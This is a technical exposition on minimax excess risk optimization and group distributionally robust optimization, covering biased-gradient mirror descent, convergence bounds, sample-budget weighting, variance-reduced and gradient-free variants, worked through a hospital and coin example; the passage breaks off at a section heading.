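The MERO time includes almost seven and a half hours for fitting the four reference models, which could have run in parallel on separate machines. With added noise, the moment objective matched MERO on the worst group. Its average accuracy was lower than MERO's on both the original data (89.3% against 92.5%) and the noisy data (71.3% against 73.9%). These results suggest that the moment objective is a reasonable way to save computing time when there are many groups. They give no reason to expect it to produce a better model than MERO with good references, and the identity behind it holds only for squared loss.

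## Stochastic mirror descent with biased gradients

The multi-stage method finishes training its reference models before it starts on the shared model. Algorithm 1, also from Zhang and colleagues, trains them side by side, so the hospitals can stop at any time with a usable model. The reference models are poor in the early rounds, which biases the updates of the group weights. The main theoretical result is that this bias shrinks fast enough for the method to still approach the MERO solution.

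### Mirror descent for the model and the weights

An ordinary gradient step moves from w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η the step size, and then to the nearest point of W if it has left the model class. The resulting point is also the u in W that minimises

η⟨g, u⟩ + ½‖u − w‖²,

where ⟨g, u⟩ is the inner product. The left-hand term rewards moving against the gradient, and the other term penalises moving far. Mirror descent keeps this form but allows other measures of distance. The user picks a strongly convex function ν and measures how far u is from w by the gap at u between ν and its tangent at w,

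B(u, w) = ν(u) − ν(w) − ⟨∇ν(w), u − w⟩,

which is known as the Bregman distance. With ν(u) = ½‖u‖² it is half the squared distance, and the ordinary gradient step comes back.

For the group weights, Zhang and colleagues use ν(q) = Σ q_i ln q_i. The Bregman distance is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel (2008), in *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm*, give the exact solution of the step for this choice. If h_i is the estimated excess risk of group i, the new weight is

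q_i exp(η h_i) / Σ_j q_j exp(η h_j),

which is the exponential update from Agarwal and Zhang's game.

This distance suits weights because it works well with many groups. Each of the m estimated excesses lies between −1 and 1, but the Euclidean length of the vector they form can reach √m, and the error bounds for ordinary gradient steps depend on that length. The bounds for the exponential update depend instead on the largest entry and on ln m, the greatest divergence of any weighting from equal weights.

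### One round of Algorithm 1

The algorithm maintains a shared model w, group weights q and, for each group, an auxiliary model v_i trained only on that group. All the models start from the same point, and the weights start equal. Each round has six steps.

1. Draw one new record z_i from every group.
2. Move each auxiliary model v_i one mirror-descent step to reduce its loss on z_i.
3. Update w̄_i, the average of the values that v_i has taken so far, leaving out the one just computed.
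4. Compute the gradient for the shared model, Σ q_i ∇ℓ(w; z_i), and the estimated excess of each group, h_i = ℓ(w; z_i) − ℓ(w̄_i; z_i).
5. Move w one step against its gradient, and apply the exponential update to q.
6. Update w̄ and q̄, the averages of the values that w and q have taken. These are the output if the run stops here.

Because step 3 leaves out the newest value, w̄_i has not yet been trained on the record z_i, so the record is a fair test of it. The same record can therefore be used to train the auxiliary model, train the shared model and estimate the excess.

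All step sizes fall in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the round number, so the user does not have to fix the number of rounds in advance. The averages weight each value by its step size, so the first quarter of the rounds carries about half the total weight. Updating a running average requires only its latest value, so the algorithm does not store records or old models. However, it computes about twice as many gradients per round as the same method for group DRO, because every record trains two models.

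In the coin example, group 1's outcome is always 0.1, group 2's is a fair coin, and w can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a round begins with the shared model at 0.2, the weights still equal, and the averaged auxiliary models at 0.08 and 0.30. Group 2's auxiliary model has further to move because all models start at 0. In this round the coin gives 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome drawn | 0.1 | 1 |
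| Loss of the shared model | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Loss of the group's averaged model | 0.0004 | 0.49 |
| Estimated excess in this round | 0.0096 | 0.15 |
| Average estimate over both coin outcomes | 0.0096 | 0.05 |
| True excess of the shared model | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gradient for the shared model is 0.5 × 2(0.2 − 0.1) + 0.5 × 2(0.2 − 1) = −0.7. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0.2 to 0.27. With a step size of 1 for the weights, the update multiplies them by exp(0.0096) and exp(0.15), and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.465 and 0.535.

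The auxiliary models take their own gradient steps. If v_2 is at 0.40, its gradient is 2(0.40 − 1) = −1.2 and it moves to 0.52. The new value enters w̄_2 only in the next round.

If the coin had given 0, the shared model would have moved to 0.17 and group 2's estimated excess would have been −0.05, so its weight would have fallen to 0.485. Because individual rounds are this noisy, the step sizes have to be small and the output has to be an average. Subtracting the auxiliary model's loss on the same record already reduces this noise. Group 2's estimate varies by 0.20 between the two coin outcomes, while the shared model's raw loss varies by 0.60.

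### The bias in the weight updates

The gradient for the shared model, averaged over the two coin outcomes, is −0.2, which equals the gradient of the true weighted risk at w = 0.2. The two are equal in general because the minimal risks do not appear in that gradient.

The estimated excesses are different. Given everything that happened before the round, the expected value of h_i is

R_i(w) − R_i(w̄_i) = [R_i(w) − R_i*] − β_i, where β_i = R_i(w̄_i) − R_i*.

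The bias β_i is the gap between the risk of group i's averaged model and the lowest risk the model class can achieve on that group. It is the reference error δ_i of the previous section, except that it now changes from round to round. Since β_i is never negative, the algorithm understates every group's excess risk on average, especially for groups whose auxiliary models learn slowly. In the worked round, β_1 is 0.0004 and β_2 is 0.04.

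The effect is strongest in the first round. All the models are still at 0, where the true excess risks are 0.01 and 0.25. But each group's averaged model equals the shared model, so both estimates are zero and the weights do not change.

As with fixed references, only differences between the biases matter. If every estimate is too low by c, the exponential update multiplies each weight by an extra factor exp(−ηc), which rescaling removes. In the worked round, the correct estimates would raise the logarithm of q_2/q_1 by 0.08 on average, but the biased ones raise it by only 0.0404, about half as much. If β_1 had also been 0.04, the estimates would have averaged −0.03 and 0.05, and the average increase would have been the correct 0.08.

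Drawing more records per round would reduce the noise in the estimates but not their bias, which only better auxiliary models would reduce.

### What the theorems guarantee

The analysis needs four assumptions:

- the model domain and all the risks R_i are convex;
- the Bregman distance from the starting point to any model is at most D²;
- no single record produces a gradient larger than G, in the norm that goes with the chosen distance;
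- losses lie between 0 and 1.

Theorem 1 concerns the auxiliary models. With step size D/(G√t), after t rounds

E[R_i(w̄_i) − R_i*] ≤ DG(3 + ln t) / [4(√(t+1) − 1)]

for every group i. The bias of each group therefore falls at a rate of about (ln t)/√t. For D = G = 1 and t = 10,000 the bound is 0.031. A companion bound holds for all groups and all rounds at once with high probability, and it is much weaker. With six groups and a 5% chance of failure, it gives 0.66 at the same point.

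Theorem 2 concerns the shared model and the weights. Write M = √(2D²G² + 2 ln m). With suitable step sizes, the expected optimisation error of the averaged pair (w̄, q̄) is at most

[(5 + 3 ln t)M + 2DG(1 + ln t)(3 + ln t + 16(1 + √ln m)√(2(1 + ln t)))] / [2(√(t+1) − 1)].

Up to constants, this is (log² t + √(log m) log^1.5 t)/√t. With high probability, a bound of the same order holds for all rounds simultaneously. The bound has some extra logarithmic factors compared with the multi-stage method because the algorithm can be stopped at any time.

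The worst-group excess risk of w̄ is at most p* plus the optimisation error, so it approaches p*, and more rounds cannot bring it below that. The excess risks all go to zero only when the groups are aligned. In the coin example, the auxiliary models approach 0.1 and 0.5, while the shared model approaches 0.3, where both groups have an excess risk of 0.04.

### How the proof handles the bias

The proof treats w and q as one point x = (w, q) and both updates as one mirror-descent step. It scales the two distances by 1/(2D²) and 1/(2 ln m), so that every x is within distance 1 of the starting point and the combined gradient has norm at most M.

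Write F_j for the true gradient in round j, with the sign of the q part reversed because the adversary maximises, and g_j for the estimate that the algorithm uses. Convexity in w and linearity in q imply that the optimisation error of the averages is at most

max over x of Σ η_j ⟨F_j, x_j − x⟩ / Σ η_j,

where η_j is the common step size, 1/(M√j). Zhang and colleagues split F_j into the estimate g_j, the sampling noise E[g_j] − g_j, and the bias F_j − E[g_j], and they bound the contribution of each to the sum. The expectations here are conditional on the rounds before j.

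**Mirror-descent regret.** The algorithm moves along the estimates g_j, so the standard analysis applies to them directly. Each step satisfies

η_j ⟨g_j, x_j − x⟩ ≤ B(x, x_j) − B(x, x_{j+1}) + η_j² M²/2.

When we add these up, all the distances cancel except the first and last, which leaves at most 1 + (M²/2) Σ η_j². With η_j = 1/(M√j), Σ η_j² grows like ln t. We then divide by Σ η_j, which grows like √t, so the regret contributes about (ln t)/√t.

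The sampling noise has mean zero in every round. The algorithm fixes x_j before drawing the records, so the products of x_j with the noise also have mean zero. But x is the point that maximises the whole sum, so it depends on all the records, and its products with the noise need not have mean zero.

The remedy is a technique from a 2009 paper by Nemirovski and co-authors. The proof introduces a second mirror-descent sequence, the ghost iterates y_j, which starts at the same point and uses the noise as its gradient. The algorithm never computes this sequence. The proof then splits x_j − x into (x_j − y_j) + (y_j − x). The noise in round j is independent of x_j and y_j given the past, so the part with x_j − y_j has expectation zero. The part with y_j − x is the regret of the ghost sequence, which the mirror-descent argument bounds by 1 + 2M² Σ η_j² for every x at once, including one chosen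 afterwards.

**Accumulated bias.** The bias affects only the q part, where it contributes

Σ η_j ⟨β_j, q − q_j⟩,

with β_j for the vector of all m biases in round j. Zhang and colleagues bound each inner product by twice the largest bias. Since q and q_j both sum to one, it is in fact at most the largest bias minus the smallest, which confirms that a common error is harmless.

By Theorem 1, the biases in round j are of order (ln j)/√j. The step sizes are of order 1/√j, so each round adds about (ln j)/j, and the total over t rounds is about ½ ln² t. Dividing by Σ η_j gives an error of order (ln² t)/√t, so the auxiliary models' errors worsen the rate only by logarithmic factors. The weighted average of a constant bias b would stay at b however long the run, and a bias that fell like 1/t^(1/4) would give a final error of that order.

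The proof of the expectation bound needs the expected value of the largest of the m biases, which can be well above the average of each one. Zhang and colleagues show that large deviations are very unlikely for each auxiliary model and derive a bound on the maximum that grows with √(ln m).

### The size of the bound

The rate is encouraging, but the constants are large. For D = G = 1 and six groups, the expectation bound in Theorem 2 has these values:

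| Rounds | Records | Bound on the expected optimisation error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 19 |
| 10 million | 60 million | 1.3 |
| 100 million | 600 million | 0.5 |

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so excess risk cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative until it falls below 1, which takes about 20 million rounds.

Nearly all of this bound comes from the bias. At 10,000 rounds, the regret and the noise contribute about 0.4 of the 19, so the bound would be informative if the minimal risks were known. Part of the bias term is slack in the proof. Using the spread instead of twice the largest bias would halve it, and the proof also replaces 2(√(j+1) − 1) with √j/2, which is nearly four times smaller for large j. Fixing both steps lowers the bound to about 3, which is still uninformative. Most of what remains comes from the factor of 16, which the proof needs to control the largest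 bias.

The algorithm did far better than Theorem 2 guarantees in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on census data with six groups, where the worst-group excess risk fell to 0.03 within 10,000 rounds. Theorem 2 shows that the bias does not stop convergence and how the error scales with t and m, but its bound is too loose to use for deciding how many records the hospitals should collect.

### Comparison with group DRO

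Group DRO has no gradient bias, so the number of records it needs is the natural baseline. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) proves that, for every algorithm that draws T records, there is a problem with m groups on which its expected error is at least of order √(m/T). Guaranteeing an expected error of ε therefore takes at least about m/ε² records.

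In the hard problems, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1. The last group has risk δθ + ½, and all the others have risk δ(1 − θ) + ½, where the ½ is the mean of a coin that θ does not affect. The worst group's risk is lowest at θ = ½. If the coin's mean rises by δ in one of the other groups, that group becomes the worst for every θ, and the best choice moves to θ = 1. Detecting a change of δ in a coin takes about 1/δ² tosses, and since the change could be in any of these groups, the learner needs about that many tosses in nearly all of them.

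Zhang and colleagues cite this bound when they call their own rate nearly optimal. The proof does not apply to MERO as it stands, because raising the mean of a group's coin raises the group's risk and its minimal risk by the same amount, so subtracting the minimal risk removes the change. The excess risks are δθ and δ(1 − θ) both before and after the change, and the MERO solution stays at ½.

The argument does work for MERO if the hidden change affects a slope instead of a level. Let the loss be θ when a coin shows heads and 1 − θ when it shows tails. With a fair coin, every θ has a risk of ½, so the excess is zero everywhere. Give the last group a coin with heads probability ½ − δ, which makes its excess 2δ(1 − θ), and give all the other groups fair coins. The MERO solution is then θ = 1. If one of the other groups instead has heads probability ½ + δ, its excess is 2δθ and the solution moves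 to ½. Any single θ is at least δ/2 worse than the best choice in one of the two cases, so the learner again needs about 1/δ² records from nearly every group. MERO therefore also needs at least order m/ε² records in the worst case, and Algorithm 1 matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

The known methods for group DRO differ mainly in how they draw records. Zhang and colleagues analyse the simplest, which is mirror descent with one record from every group in each round. Its error after T rounds is of order √((log m)/T).

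Other methods draw a single record per round. Soma and colleagues pick group i with probability q_i, update w using that record's gradient, and estimate the vector of all risks by putting ℓ/q_i in position i and zero elsewhere. The estimate is unbiased because the probability of drawing group i cancels the division by q_i. Their GDRO-EXP3 combines this estimate with the exponential update, while GDRO-TINF measures distance with a different entropy, which removes the factor of log m. An earlier method by Sagawa and colleagues (2020) picks the group uniformly at random, which makes the gradients much noisier.

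| Method | Records per round | Error after T rounds | Records for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 1 | m√(log m / T) | m² log m / ε² |
| Mirror descent on all groups | m | √(log m / T) | m log m / ε² |
| GDRO-EXP3 | 1 | √(m log m / T) | m log m / ε² |
| GDRO-TINF | 1 | √(m / T) | m / ε² |
| Algorithm 1 (for MERO) | m | (log² T + √(log m) log^1.5 T) / √T | m / ε², times powers of logarithms |

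GDRO-TINF matches the lower bound, though its proof is disputed. Zhang and colleagues object that the analysis by Soma and colleagues mishandles a subtle dependence of the adversary's losses on its own earlier choices, which affect w. Their own method uses a variant of EXP3 that allows for this dependence, and they prove an error of order √(m log m / T) with high probability. The m log m / ε² bound therefore holds whether or not their objection is correct.

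The constants are also much smaller for group DRO. With 60,000 records, six groups and comparable values of D and G, the bound is about 0.03 for GDRO-TINF, compared with 19 for Algorithm 1.

Some group DRO problems need fewer records than the worst case. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers problems in which, for every model, a small set of groups has clearly higher risks than the rest. The main term in the number of records needed then grows with the size of that set instead of with m. Very noisy groups produce such gaps, so the differences in noise that can give group DRO a poor solution can also let it find that solution with fewer records. MERO subtracts those differences, so it would need similar gaps in the excess risks to get the same benefit.

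If MERO also drew only one record per round, a group with a low weight would rarely supply data to train its auxiliary model. That model would learn slowly and its bias would stay high, which would make the group's excess risk look small and keep its weight low. Drawing from every group in every round prevents this loop, but it requires even the smallest hospital to supply a fixed amount of data each round.

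### Biased gradients in other minimax problems

Juditsky and colleagues allowed for biased gradients in saddle-point problems before Zhang and colleagues did, using a related method called stochastic mirror-prox. This method takes a trial step, evaluates the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to take the real step from the original point. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the bias never exceeds a constant μ. The error then has one part that falls with the number of steps and a constant part, 2μΩ, where Ω measures the size of the domain.

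Such a result would be too pessimistic for MERO. A single μ has to cover the first rounds, when the auxiliary models have learned nothing, so the error floor would never fall. A general bound also does not account for the cancellation of errors common to all groups. In the combined norm for w and q with six groups, 2μΩ is about 5.4 times the largest bias, whereas the actual effect is at most the spread of the biases. Zhang and colleagues improve on the general bound by tracking the bias round by round.

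Juditsky and colleagues also recall a limit that helps to explain why the bias is tolerable. On large problems with noisy gradients, no method's error can fall faster than 1/√t in general. The auxiliary models' errors shrink at about the rate at which the shared model could learn even with unbiased gradients.

All these results are stated in numbers of fresh records, so they bound the error on new patients. If the hospitals instead go through a stored dataset several times, a small error on that dataset does not guarantee a small one on new patients. Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026), in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, give the first analysis of the gap between these two errors for biased minimax methods. They study gradient descent on one variable with gradient ascent on the other, and examine how much the output changes when one of the n training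 records is replaced. If it changes little, the method cannot have fitted individual records closely.

Their Theorem 2 bounds this change after T steps of size η by

2η√(BT) + 4(√B̄ + G̃/n)ηT.

Here B reflects how much the gradient estimates differ between the two datasets when the models are the same, B̄ reflects how much their biases differ, and G̃ bounds the change in the underlying gradients. The bias term grows with T, while the term for the estimates grows only with √T, so with 10,000 steps √B̄ has 200 times the weight of √B. A bias that is the same for both datasets adds nothing to this bound, although it can still lead the method to the wrong solution.

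Zeng and colleagues apply the result to two methods. One estimates gradients from function values at nearby points, and the other shortens very long gradients (clipping). Both reach an error on new data of order 1/√n after about n steps, which is the best possible dependence on n. The user controls the bias by choosing the distance between the points in the first method and the length at which clipping starts in the second. MERO has no such setting, because its bias depends on how far the auxiliary models have been trained.

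That difference also keeps the theorem from applying directly to Algorithm 1. In Zeng and colleagues' set-up, the gradient estimate depends on the current pair of variables and the record drawn. In MERO it also depends on the m auxiliary models, which would change if a record were replaced. An extension would have to account for those changes too.

Their error measure is also weaker than the one in Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues. For groups, it would take each group's expected excess over training runs and bound the largest of these. A method could do well by this measure even if every run served some hospital badly, as long as it was a different hospital each time.

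### What fails without convexity

Neural networks violate the convexity assumption, and Algorithm 1 relies on it in three places.

The auxiliary models may stop improving before they reach the minimal risk. When the risk is convex, a model with excess risk always has a direction in which the risk falls. A network can settle in a local minimum above the minimal risk, and then β_i never goes to zero. Suppose that the shared model has true excess risks of 0.15 in group 1 and 0.10 in group 2, but the auxiliary model of group 1 is stuck 0.10 above its minimal risk. The estimated excesses then average 0.05 and 0.10, so the adversary keeps moving weight to group 2 however many rounds are run, although group 1 has the larger true excess risk.

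Averaging parameters is no longer safe either. Theorems 1 and 2 concern the averages w̄ and w̄_i. When the risk is convex, the risk of the averaged model is at most the average risk of the individual models. But two neural networks can make identical predictions with their internal units in a different order. Averaging their parameters then mixes unrelated units and can produce a network worse than both. Using the latest models instead avoids this problem, but the theorems do not cover them.

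Finally, the game may have no saddle point. In Agarwal and Zhang's Example 1, no model has a worst-group excess below 0.5, but against any fixed weights some model has a weighted excess of at most about 0.27. The optimisation error of every pair (w, q) is therefore at least about 0.23, however long the method runs. Gradient methods on such problems can cycle without converging, as the game in that example did when it alternated between f_1 and f_3. The general theories of Juditsky and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues both exclude these cases by assumption.

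## Unequal sample budgets, stored datasets and missing gradients

Algorithm 1 draws one fresh record from every hospital in each round and computes the gradient of the loss on it. In practice, some hospitals can supply far more records than others, the records are often stored in a fixed dataset, and gradients are unavailable for some losses. Each of these cases calls for a different method.

### Larger factors for larger groups

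Let n_i be the number of records that hospital i can supply, with n_1 ≥ … ≥ n_m. Algorithm 1 has to stop after n_m rounds, when the smallest hospital runs out of records, so its error bound is of order 1/√n_m for every hospital, up to logarithmic factors. If the largest hospital has 10,000 records and the smallest has 100, 9,900 of the largest hospital's records go unused.

Zhang and colleagues use the surplus by multiplying each excess risk by a factor p_i:

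min over w in W of max over i of p_i [R_i(w) − R_i*].

This is the scaled objective of SMRO with p_i in place of 1/c_i, so we again write s* for its minimum. If a model's largest weighted excess is at most s* + ε, its excess risk in group i is at most (s* + ε)/p_i. A larger p_i therefore gives a tighter guarantee for group i, provided it does not also raise ε.

In their work on group DRO, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using unequal sample budgets. The first runs for n_1 rounds and, in each round, draws a record from hospital i with probability n_i/n_1. Its error in group i is of order √n_1/n_i, ignoring logarithms. In the example, that is 0.01 for the largest hospital but 1 for the smallest, which could reach an error of about 0.1 by training only on its own records. The second draws from every hospital in every round but takes larger batches from the larger hospitals. They used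 the second method for MERO as well.

### The two stages of Algorithm 2

Algorithm 2 splits each hospital's records in half.

1. It uses n_i/2 records from hospital i to train a model w̄_i for that hospital alone, by mirror descent. The risk of w̄_i serves as the reference.
2. It spends the other n_i/2 records on the shared model, over n_m/4 rounds of the mirror-prox method. In each round, one batch of n_i/n_m records per hospital gives the gradients for the trial step, and a fresh batch of the same size gives those for the real step. The output is the average of the trial points.

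In the example, the second stage has 25 rounds. Each round uses two batches of 100 records from the large hospital and two single records from the small one.

The batches make it possible to use large factors. Averaging n_i/n_m records divides the variance of a gradient estimate by n_i/n_m, while the factor p_i multiplies it by p_i². With a factor of √(n_i/n_m), which is 10 for the large hospital, the two effects cancel. Mirror descent would gain little from this, because its error bound depends on the size of the gradient estimates, which averaging hardly changes. The bound for mirror-prox depends on their variance, provided that the risks are smooth, meaning that their gradients do not change abruptly. The references also benefit from larger budgets, because the error of w̄_i is of order 1/√n_i and so stays small even after multiplication by p_i.

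Factors can't grow indefinitely, though. Even with exact gradients, mirror-prox would have an error of order p_max/n_m after n_m/4 rounds, where p_max is the largest factor. Theorem 4 combines the errors. With high probability, every group i satisfies

R_i(w̄) − R_i* ≤ (1/p_i) [s* + C (p_max/n_m + max over j of p_j/√n_j)],

where C collects the constants of the problem and the logarithms of m and the failure probability. Besides smoothness, the theorem needs the earlier assumptions of convexity and boundedness, and a condition on the norm that ensures that averaging reduces gradient noise.

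Zhang and colleagues choose

p_i = (1/√n_m + 1) / (1/√n_m + √(n_m/n_i)).

The smallest hospital gets a factor of 1, and no factor exceeds 1 + √n_m. With this choice, p_max/n_m and every p_j/√n_j are at most (1 + 1/√n_m)/√n_m. Dividing that by p_i leaves exactly 1/n_m + 1/√n_i, which gives Corollary 5:

R_i(w̄) − R_i* ≤ s*/p_i + O((1/n_m + 1/√n_i) √(κ + ln² m)),

where κ is a small constant that depends on the norm.

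For the large hospital in the example, p_i = 1.1/0.2 = 5.5. Its error scale 1/n_m + 1/√n_i is 0.02, compared with 0.1 for 1/√n_m. A million records would only lower it to 0.011, because the shared model still gets 25 rounds. More records stop helping much once n_i exceeds n_m², which is 10,000 here.

### The cost to small groups

If the groups are aligned, s* is zero and the guarantee contains only the error term (Corollary 6). Otherwise it also includes s*/p_i, which is largest for the smallest hospital. Since every factor is between 1 and p_max, s* lies between p* and p_max times p*. As with SMRO, a small group's excess may therefore be several times the optimal worst-group excess, even with unlimited data.

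Suppose group 1 in the coin example has 10,000 records and the coin has 100. The weighted objective minimises the larger of 5.5(w − 0.1)² and (w − 0.5)², which gives w = 0.22. The table adds the error scales, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Group 1 (10,000 records) | Group 2 (100 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess at the optimum, all factors 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Excess at the optimum, weighted | 0.014 | 0.079 |
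| With error scale, all factors 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| With error scale, weighted | 0.034 | 0.19 |

The weighting helps the large group a lot but makes the small one worse off. If the only goal is to protect the worst-off hospital, keeping the factors equal is safer, even though the surplus then does not improve the guarantee.

Weighting suits MERO better than it suits group DRO, because in group DRO the factor also multiplies the noise. Suppose a large and a small group share a best model, which has a risk of 0.2 in each, and their factors are 5.5 and 1. The large group's weighted raw risk is at least 1.1 for every model, while the small group's cannot exceed 1 if losses lie between 0 and 1. Weighted group DRO would therefore minimise only the large group's risk. In weighted MERO, the factors multiply only the excess risk, so the shared best model has a weighted excess of zero in both groups.

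### Faster optimisation on a stored dataset

When the records are already in a file, the hospitals can revisit them, and the main concern is the amount of computation. In *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) use this repeated access to reduce the noise in the gradients. They treat the average losses on the stored records as the risks and count the gradient evaluations needed to bring the optimisation error on those records down to ε.

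Their method for group DRO, called ALEG, relies on variance reduction. From time to time it computes the exact gradient over the whole dataset at a reference point, the snapshot. Between snapshots, it draws one stored record from every group at each step and uses the estimate

gradient on these records at the current point − gradient on the same records at the snapshot + exact gradient at the snapshot.

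The difference between the first two terms, averaged over the draw, equals the change in the true gradient, so the estimate is unbiased. Its noise shrinks as the current point approaches the snapshot, because the same records then produce nearly the same gradient at both points.

In the coin example, suppose half the stored tosses are 1 and half are 0, the snapshot is w = 0.30 and the current model is w = 0.32. The plain gradient estimate for w is −1.36 or 0.64, depending on the record. The corrected estimate is −0.36 for either record, which is the exact gradient. The adversary also needs the risk, whose true value is 0.2824. Estimating it from a single loss gives 0.10 or 0.46, while the corrected estimate is 0.26 or 0.30.

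ALEG combines these estimates with a version of mirror-prox. The trial step uses the exact gradient from the snapshot, so it needs no new records, and the real step uses the corrected estimate at the trial point. Both steps pull slightly towards the snapshot. Each new snapshot is an average of the points visited since the previous one.

The method also draws a record from every group at each step. A method that draws one record from the whole dataset has to scale that record's contribution up by the number of groups, m, to keep the estimate unbiased, so its estimate of the m risks has one very large entry and zeros elsewhere. Drawing from every group keeps all the entries at their natural size. Each step takes m times as much work, but the gradient estimate changes m times less abruptly as the point moves. Overall, this reduces the work by a factor of √m compared with an earlier variance-reduced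 method by Alacaoglu and Malitsky.

Let n̄ be the average number of stored records per group. With n̄ steps between snapshots, computing the exact gradient and taking the steps both cost on the order of m n̄ evaluations. After S snapshots, the expected error is of order √(ln m/n̄)/S. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about √(ln m/n̄)/ε snapshots, or

m√(n̄ ln m)/ε

evaluations in total. The cost grows with 1/ε, whereas for mirror descent it grows with 1/ε².

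For MERO, Yu and colleagues use a method called ALEM, which runs ALEG first to compute each group's reference and then to train the shared model. The references are accurate enough for ALEM to have the same complexity as ALEG, up to logarithmic factors. The theory requires convex risks and smooth losses with bounded gradients, but the loss on an individual record need not be convex.

The table compares the methods for MERO with m = 10, n̄ = 10,000 and ε = 0.001. It leaves out constants and ALEM's extra logarithmic factors. It also counts each refit in Agarwal and Zhang's game as a single pass through the data, which favours the game.

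| Method | Order of cost | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting in every round | m n̄ ln(m n̄)/ε² | 1.2 trillion |
| Mirror descent in two stages | m ln m/ε² | 23 million |
| ALEM | m√(n̄ ln m)/ε | 1.5 million |

Variance reduction is worthwhile only when the target error ε is below √(ln m/n̄), which is about 0.015 here; otherwise, plain mirror descent is enough. At that threshold, mirror descent and ALEM both use about m n̄ evaluations, or one pass through the data.

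For many problems, that much accuracy is enough, because the sampling error in the general guarantees is larger than the break-even value. This sampling error is of order √((d + ln m)/n̄), where d measures the complexity of the model class. Reducing the optimisation error far below the sampling error fits the stored records more closely without improving results for new patients by as much. The case for ALEM is stronger when the sampling error falls as 1/n̄, as it does for squared loss, a convex class and aligned groups. With d = 10, the sampling error is then about 0.001, so stopping at an optimisation error of 0.015 would lose most of the accuracy the data allow.

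Yu and colleagues tested ALEM on synthetic data with 25 groups, flipping between 5% and 20% of each group's labels. They also trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, treating each class as a group. On both datasets, ALEM reduced the largest excess risk faster and more steadily than two-stage mirror descent or the refitting game. The refitting game took by far the longest to run.

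The CIFAR-100 experiment tests speed and provides little evidence for the excess-risk objective. When a group contains a single class, a classifier that always predicts that class has almost no loss on the group. The minimal risks are therefore all close to zero, so MERO nearly coincides with group DRO. The synthetic data, where the noise differs between groups, are closer to the problem that MERO is meant to solve.

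### Training without gradients

Sometimes the hospitals can compute a model's loss but not its gradient, for instance because the loss comes from a simulator that returns only a number. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Mirror Descent Algorithms for Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Gu and Xu, 2024) adapts Algorithm 1 to use only function values, which is what "zeroth-order" means.

Let d now be the number of parameters in the model. For a record z, the method picks a random direction u of length 1, compares the losses at w and at a nearby point w + μu, and forms the estimate

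d · [ℓ(w + μu; z) − ℓ(w; z)]/μ · u.

The ratio approximates the slope of the loss in the direction u. A random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length, and the factor d corrects for this. The method trains both the shared model and the auxiliary models with these estimates, averaging over several records and directions in each round. The update of the group weights stays the same because it uses only losses.

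The model's gradient estimate, which was unbiased in Algorithm 1, is now biased because the slope between two separate points is not exactly the slope at w. For smooth losses, this bias is at most proportional to μ. Gu and Xu reduce μ in proportion to 1/√t, so the bias shrinks during training. The estimated excess risks are also still biased.

A loss with kinks, such as the absolute error, needs an extra precaution because its slope can change suddenly between the two points. Gu and Xu first move w by a small random amount, then compare the loss there with the loss a much smaller distance away. The random move makes the comparison unlikely to fall right next to a kink.

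For both kinds of loss, they state an expected optimisation error of order 1/√t after t rounds. Two steps in the proof need repair. They average only the second half of the iterates to remove a factor of log t, but their assumptions bound distances only from the starting point. For the group weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the halfway point has no fixed bound, because a weight can be very close to zero by then. Averaging all the iterates avoids the problem but brings the logarithms back. The proof also applies a bound on each auxiliary model's average bias to the average of the largest bias, which can be up to m times as large. Neither repair changes the dependence on t by more than logarithmic factors.

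The more serious drawback is that the bounds grow with the number of parameters, d, which the notation 1/√t omits. They are of order d/√t, so reaching an error of ε takes about d²/ε² rounds. For a linear score on twenty test results and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 rounds, compared with 100 for a method with gradients, ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases. For a network with a million parameters, the factor d² is a trillion.

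The method needs this many rounds partly because its step sizes are conservative. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the expected squared length of the gradient estimate grows only about as fast as d, but Gu and Xu bound it by a multiple of d² for smooth losses. For losses with kinks, their bound is of order d log d once t is large compared with d, yet they still use steps proportional to 1/d. Steps proportional to 1/√(d log d) would reduce the number of rounds to about d log d/ε², the order that Gu and Xu cite from Duchi and co-authors for ordinary convex minimisation. The linear score would then need about 6,000 rounds. A network with a million parameters would still need about 14 million times as many rounds as with gradients, so the method is practical only for small models.

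## Excess risk over a neighbourhood of one distribution

A hospital may want a model that also works for next year's patients, or for a clinic from which it has no records. It then has one observed distribution, P_0, and a guess at how far the future distribution might be from it, but no list of groups. Both objectives can still be defined by taking the maximum over a neighbourhood of P_0, meaning every distribution Q within a chosen distance of it. DRO minimises the largest R_Q(w), the risk of model w under Q, and MERO minimises the largest R_Q(w) − R_Q*, where R_Q* is the minimal risk under Q.

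The two common kinds of neighbourhood differ in what the adversary may change. An f-divergence neighbourhood lets it reweight the patient records in P_0. If r(z) is the importance weight of record z, the f-divergence is the average of f(r(z)) under P_0, where f is convex with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A simpler neighbourhood of the same type only requires r(z) ≤ b.

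A Wasserstein neighbourhood lets the adversary change the records themselves rather than only reweight them, so the adversary can produce patients who never occur in P_0. The 2-Wasserstein distance between P_0 and Q is the smallest root-mean-square change to the records that turns one distribution into the other. Changing every record by 0.1 gives a distance of at most 0.1, as does changing one record in a hundred by 1.

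### The adversary's problem is no longer easy

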